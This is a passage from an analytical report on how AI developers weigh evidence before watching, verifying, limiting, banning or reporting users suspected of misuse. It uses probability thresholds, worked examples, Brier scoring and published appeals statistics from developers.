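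Betts's argument explains the Yom Kippur failure well, since the false alarm in May made the real warning in October easier to dismiss. It is less persuasive about the Illinois pump, because a phone call would have prevented that mistake without any agency reform. Some failures are inevitable, but we can't tell from his argument which ones were. An organisation could therefore use it to excuse carelessness unless it checks whether someone skipped an easy test or ignored an expert who was right.

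### Hindsight and selection

Knowing how a case ended makes it hard to judge fairly what people should have seen. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those told an outcome rated it as more predictable than those who were not. The commission on Iraq acknowledged in *Case Study* that hindsight is an occupational hazard of official inquiries. Anyone judging the decision OpenAI made before the Tumbler Ridge shooting faces the same difficulty.

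A fairer test would mix the record of a known failure with records of similar cases that ended harmlessly, hide the outcomes and ask reviewers to pick out the dangerous ones. If they could not tell the Egyptian attack from Egypt's earlier exercises, it would be harder to blame the analysts of 1973. Inquiries rarely do this. They work backwards from a known outcome, as the Illinois investigators did when they found the Russian login.

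The cases are also famous because something went wrong. The same signs and habits of thought may have been present in hundreds of correct judgements that no historian has written about. Analysts with a fixed theory were wrong in 1973, but such analysts may have been right most of the time. Jervis himself pointed out that, for this reason, studying only failures cannot establish what causes them.

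The cases also can't show whether false alarms or missed threats are more common. Suppose that over several decades an agency raises 200 false alarms and misses 10 attacks, and historians write about four of the false alarms and eight of the missed attacks. Their readers will see twice as many misses as false alarms, although false alarms were 20 times as common. If the agency also missed 500 plots that fell apart before anyone noticed them, misses would be more common than false alarms, but readers couldn't learn that from the books either.

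Secrecy also leaves the record incomplete. Most false alarms end without publicity. ICS-CERT named the organisation involved in the Illinois incident because the original report had leaked, and it called doing so "highly unusual". Some missed threats stay hidden for years, and Western governments learned much of what they know about Biopreparat from defectors. Published evidence can also be withdrawn. The National Security Archive reports that in 2025 the State Department removed 15 pages about Able Archer from its official history.

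Some cases don't fit either category. Israelis remembered their mobilisation in May 1973 as a false alarm, but historians still disagree about why Egypt did not attack that spring. If the mobilisation helped to deter Sadat, then the warning that prompted it was successful, even though it made the next warning harder to believe.

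## How much evidence each response needs

A developer has several mild options, unlike a government deciding whether to mobilise its army, and it can act on weak evidence if a mistake would do little harm. For example, asking a user for identification needs much less justification than sending the police to their home.

### Seven responses

The table lists the main responses, roughly from mildest to gravest.

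| Response | Whom a mistake harms | Whether the developer can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the account more closely | The user, whose private conversations strangers read | No, though the user may never find out |
| Asking for verification | Honest users who lack the right documents or have good reason to stay anonymous | Mostly, by deleting the documents |
| Limiting capabilities | Users whose work depends on the blocked features | Yes, apart from the lost time |
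| Banning | The user, and any colleagues or customers who rely on the account | Partly, since access can return but a missed deadline can't |
| Telling other developers or a likely victim | The user, who may lose access elsewhere, and the supposed victim, who responds to a false alarm | Hardly, once others have acted on the information |
| Referral | The user and anyone at home when the police arrive | No |
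| Public attribution | The person, company or country that the developer names | Rarely, because many readers never see the correction |

Developers already use some of these responses in sequence. OpenAI's 2024 report under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) describes an automated system that tracks each account's violations and warns the user that they could lose the account. If the misuse continues, OpenAI may disable one service or close the account. Warnings are a good first step with careless users, but they also alert criminals that the developer has noticed their misuse.

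The harm from a mistaken ban depends partly on what else the user loses. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, people whose individual accounts Anthropic has banned for breaking its usage policy can still log in to download their data. The father in San Francisco whom Google reported could not do this.

Telling someone outside the developer can be a milder response than a ban. A developer can warn an organisation that somebody has a file of its employees' passwords without naming the user. If the warning is mistaken, the organisation's security staff lose an afternoon checking it. Their reply may also show whether the organisation had hired someone to test its security. Naming the user to other developers is riskier. They may ban an innocent person too, and if the first developer hears about those bans, it may mistake them for independent evidence when they were based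 on its own suspicion.

Public attribution needs the most evidence, and a developer can usually stop the harm without it. *JP 3-12*, the US military's 2018 manual on cyberspace operations, makes a similar distinction. Commanders don't necessarily need to know who is attacking a network to defend it, but before they respond against a suspected attacker, they have to weigh the consequences of blaming the wrong party and consider that somebody may have staged the attack to mislead them.

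### Deriving a threshold

Suppose *p* is the probability that a user is misusing the model. If the developer acts, there is a probability of 1 − *p* that it has acted wrongly, at a cost of *W*. If it does nothing, there is a probability of *p* that it should have acted, at a cost of *N*. Acting has the lower expected cost when

*(1 − p) × W < p × N*

which rearranges to

*p > W / (W + N)*

The threshold depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other. If wrongly banning an account is as bad as wrongly leaving it open, the threshold for banning is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%. If wrongly doing nothing is 19 times as bad as asking an honest user for identification, the threshold for asking is 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%.

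*N* should include only the harm that the response would prevent. If a ban would already stop most of a password thief's work, *N* for a police referral includes only the extra harm that the police could prevent. That is one reason to set a high threshold for referring someone to the police for password theft.

### The password stealer at three probabilities

The table applies invented cost ratios to the account with the password stealer. As calculated earlier, the chance that its user was already attacking people was 0.9% after the detector's flag, 31% after a reviewer found the file of real credentials, and 90% after the stolen card.

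| Response | Cost of wrong action : wrong inaction | Threshold | At 0.9% | At 31% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | 1 : 19 | 5% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Temporary limits | 1 : 3 | 25% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ban | 1 : 1 | 50% | No | No | Yes |
| Referral | 4 : 1 | 80% | No | No | Yes |

When the flag is the only evidence, the developer should do no more than watch the user. Asking all 10,089 flagged users for identification would be worthwhile only if ignoring an attacker were more than 111 times as bad as bothering an innocent user. Users with all three signs have a 90% chance of being attackers, which justifies a referral, but two of every 20 would not have attacked anyone. The police might still want to talk to those two because they paid with stolen cards.

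These probabilities are for operational misuse. In the earlier invented counts, a user with a 31% chance of operational misuse had a 66% chance of being some kind of criminal, including one still preparing. A developer that bans people for preparing to steal passwords should use the 66% figure. It may also want to set the threshold for these bans above 50%, because someone still preparing does less immediate harm.

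Passing a threshold shows only that a response is better than doing nothing. Suppose a wrong ban does 10 points of harm, and so does failing to stop an attacker. Temporary limits do 2 points of harm to an innocent user and prevent 6 of the attacker's 10. If the probability of misuse is 60%, the expected harm is 6 points for doing nothing, 4 for a ban and 3.2 for temporary limits. That probability is above the ban's 50% threshold, but temporary limits are the better choice until it reaches about 67%.

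Milder steps can also produce evidence. Of the 145 flagged accounts with a file of real credentials in the earlier counts, 95 belonged to criminals and 50 to testers and students. Suppose the developer checks every user's identity and stated purpose, and 40 of the testers and students pass but only 19 of the criminals do. Criminals then make up 88% of the users who fail and 32% of those who pass. The developer still can't be sure about any one user, but it has much better grounds for treating those who fail differently from those who pass.

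### Where the formula strains

The formula sets uncomfortably low thresholds when someone might die. Suppose that failing to refer a future killer is 10,000 times as bad as sending the police to a harmless person. The threshold is then about 0.01%, so the developer could end up referring 10,000 harmless people for each killer. If a police visit would prevent one killing in ten, the threshold rises only to about 0.1%.

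One problem with this calculation is that it assumes a mistaken referral does the same harm however many referrals there are. Suppose a police unit can properly investigate 50 people a month. A developer that refers only its 50 most worrying users might include 10 who are dangerous. With a lower threshold, it might refer 500 users, including 14 dangerous ones. If the unit can't tell them apart and picks 50 at random, it will investigate an average of 1.4 dangerous people instead of 10. Ranking the referrals by urgency would help, but a developer should also find out how many cases the police can handle before it lowers its threshold.

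Different mistakes also harm different people. Mistaken bans hurt innocent users and missed attacks hurt strangers, while the developer mostly faces bad publicity and lawsuits. A developer that considers only its own losses will choose whichever threshold protects the company. Giansante worried that companies with nothing to lose from a missed threat will do too little. Since the Tumbler Ridge shooting, companies may instead be under pressure to do too much, because a missed killer makes headlines and a pointless police visit usually doesn't.

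Some actions are wrong whatever the calculation shows. Suppose a user has a 30% chance of being a scammer, and scammers are three times as likely as honest users to have that user's nationality. Taking nationality into account would raise the probability to 56%, which is above the threshold for a ban, but banning the user on that basis would still be discrimination.

The law can also rule out a response. At 90%, the password stealer passes the threshold for a referral, but the emergency exception in the US Stored Communications Act covers only danger of death or serious injury. The developer would need another legal basis for giving the police the user's messages. The EU has designated ChatGPT as a service with at least 45 million monthly users there. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* explains that OpenAI's duties therefore include assessing and reducing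 the service's risks to fundamental rights, and that it had four months to comply.

Developers' published standards for referral contain no probabilities. OpenAI's "imminent and credible risk" could mean 5% to one reviewer and 60% to another. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) states that Anthropic reported two users to the police within six weeks, one of whom had allegedly threatened its chief executive. According to the paper, Anthropic had published no threshold for either report. Anthropic does have a published rule for emergencies, but it doesn't specify how sure a reviewer has to be. Even an unpublished number would help reviewers notice when they disagree, as Sherman Kent's colleagues disagreed about the meaning of "serious possibility".

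### Banning or watching

OpenAI's stated default is to ban, and it aims to revoke access immediately once it has found a bannable offence. It also shares what it has learned with partners where appropriate.

A ban closes one account, but it also stops the developer from seeing what the user is doing. The user may also come back, as the operator of the chikungunya platform and the Tumbler Ridge shooter did. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that a likely Russian influence operation had also returned. If the developer keeps watching instead, it may find the user's other accounts, servers and victims, but the user can keep using the model in the meantime.

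Armed forces face a similar choice when they are secretly monitoring an enemy's network, because attacking it may reveal their access. American planners weigh the risks of such an action against achieving the same objective in another way, a comparison they call intelligence gain/loss. *JP 3-12* says they should do this, wherever practicable, before any action on an adversary's or third party's network that could expose their sources and methods. Later doctrine also calls for coordination with intelligence agencies over gain and loss, according to DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines expeditionary cyberspace operations* (2023).

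Suppose an attacker breaks into one company a day. If the developer bans the account today, there is a 60% chance that the attacker will return under another name and work unnoticed for 20 days, so the expected number of further victims is 12. If the developer watches for five days first, five more companies will be attacked, but the developer may find the attacker's other accounts and ban them all at once. If this cuts the chance of a return to 20%, the expected total is nine victims, and watching is better. If it cuts the chance only to 40%, the expected total is 13, and the developer should ban the account immediately.

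In practice, the case for banning is stronger than this example suggests. The five extra victims are nearly certain, while the benefit of watching is a guess. Attackers can also do a lot of damage in five days. Anthropic describes a break-in at an enterprise software company that went from first access to bulk data theft in only hours. And a developer that leaves an account open is still supplying the model, unlike an army that only listens to an enemy's radio. Watching is easier to defend while a user is preparing and has no victims yet, or when a propaganda account is reaching almost nobody.

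A developer can investigate and act at the same time. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic banned accounts and notified affected organisations during the ten days it spent mapping the campaign. A developer can also keep an account open but block its most dangerous requests. An attacker who notices the blocks may leave, but if the developer hides them, an innocent user gets worse service and has no decision to appeal.

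A developer loses less information by banning users if it can recognise those who return. *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (2022) studied 8,551 pairs of Wikipedia accounts, each made up of a banned account and a later one opened by the same person. The new accounts resembled the old ones in their usernames, the pages they edited and their writing style. A classifier that ranked the possible banned accounts for each new one nearly always put the right match at or near the top. It was less accurate at spotting returning users early on, scoring a returning user above another user about 85% of the time. When predicting who would evade a ban in future, it scored the evader above a non-evader 78% of the time.

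These results are encouraging, but the study could include only people whose return someone had noticed. Wikipedia also keeps a public history of edits, whereas a developer that deletes its logs after 30 days may have little to compare a new account with. A reseller relay adds another difficulty because it mixes the habits of many people.

### Learning from outcomes

A developer must record its judgements before it learns what happened if it wants to check whether they are sound. Reviewers could write down a probability for a specific claim, such as "this user has stolen passwords from at least one organisation". The developer could then ask the police what they found after each referral, compare the account's activity with victims' records, and track successful appeals. It could also have a second reviewer examine a sample of cleared cases without knowing the first reviewer's decision.

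The developer could then grade the probabilities with Brier scores, as the forecasting tournaments did. A true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. The score is the average squared difference between these values and the reviewer's probabilities, so lower is better. The table compares two invented reviewers.

| Account | Result | Cautious forecast | Squared error | Bold forecast | Squared error |
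|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Attacker | 90% | 0.01 | 100% | 0 |
| B | Attacker | 60% | 0.16 | 100% | 0 |
| C | Harmless | 30% | 0.09 | 100% | 1 |
| D | Harmless | 10% | 0.01 | 0% | 0 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.07** | | **0.25** |

The bold reviewer was right about three of the four accounts but scored 0.25, the same as someone who wrote 50% every time. The score heavily penalises being certain and wrong, which is sensible when a reviewer's certainty can get a person banned or reported.

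A good score can also mislead when misuse is rare. A reviewer who rated all 10,089 accounts flagged by the password-stealer detector at 0% would miss all 90 attackers and still score about 0.009. Developers should therefore compare reviewers on the same cases, preferably difficult ones. They should also check whether about 30% of the accounts rated at 30% turned out to belong to attackers.

The developer's own actions can make outcomes hard to interpret. If a user never attacks anyone after a referral, the police may have prevented an attack or visited someone harmless. Referrals are better judged by facts that already existed at the time, such as whether the user had a weapon or a written plan, or was stalking someone. Appeals are also imperfect evidence, because a persuasive criminal may win one.

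### What developers publish

The table lists the appeals figures in Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and two editions of its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), along with percentages calculated from them.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
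| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Appeals equaled between 3% and 4% of bans in all three periods, but their success rate more than tripled after late 2025. Anthropic may have made more mistakes in 2026, or its reviewers may have become more generous. The reasons for the bans may also have changed, and some successful appeals may have concerned where the user was rather than whether they had misused Claude.

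Other online services have reversed a larger share of the decisions that users appealed. According to the European Commission, they have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions appealed since the DSA began to apply. But these include decisions to remove or hide individual posts, so the 30% rate is not a good benchmark for account bans.

Outsiders also have difficulty checking whether a company handled an appeal correctly. Appeals Centre's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes between EU users and online platforms that an independent body reviewed outside court. In the vast majority of cases about account suspensions, the platforms were unable or unwilling to provide the content reviewers needed. An AI developer would also be unable to provide it if it had already deleted the conversations.

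OpenAI publishes less about whether its decisions were right. Its transparency page counts government requests and child-safety reports but gives no results for ban appeals or violence referrals. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* refers readers to separate data files for complaints by European users. The 2024 report has a section on accuracy and possible error rates, but for account closures it describes only how experts check and train the human reviewers. OpenAI has promised to share "meaningful findings" in its forthcoming Community Safety Report, but Rijo points out that this leaves the company to decide what is meaningful.

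Anthropic's child-safety figures are a better model for reporting referrals. For the first half of 2026, the company lists 12,614 reports based on matches with known files separately from 2,018 based on a classifier's judgement of new material. OpenAI could separate violence referrals in which the user named a target from those in which they didn't, and publish how often the police found a real danger in each group. That would show whether OpenAI's more flexible criteria lead the police to dangerous people or mostly to harmless ones.
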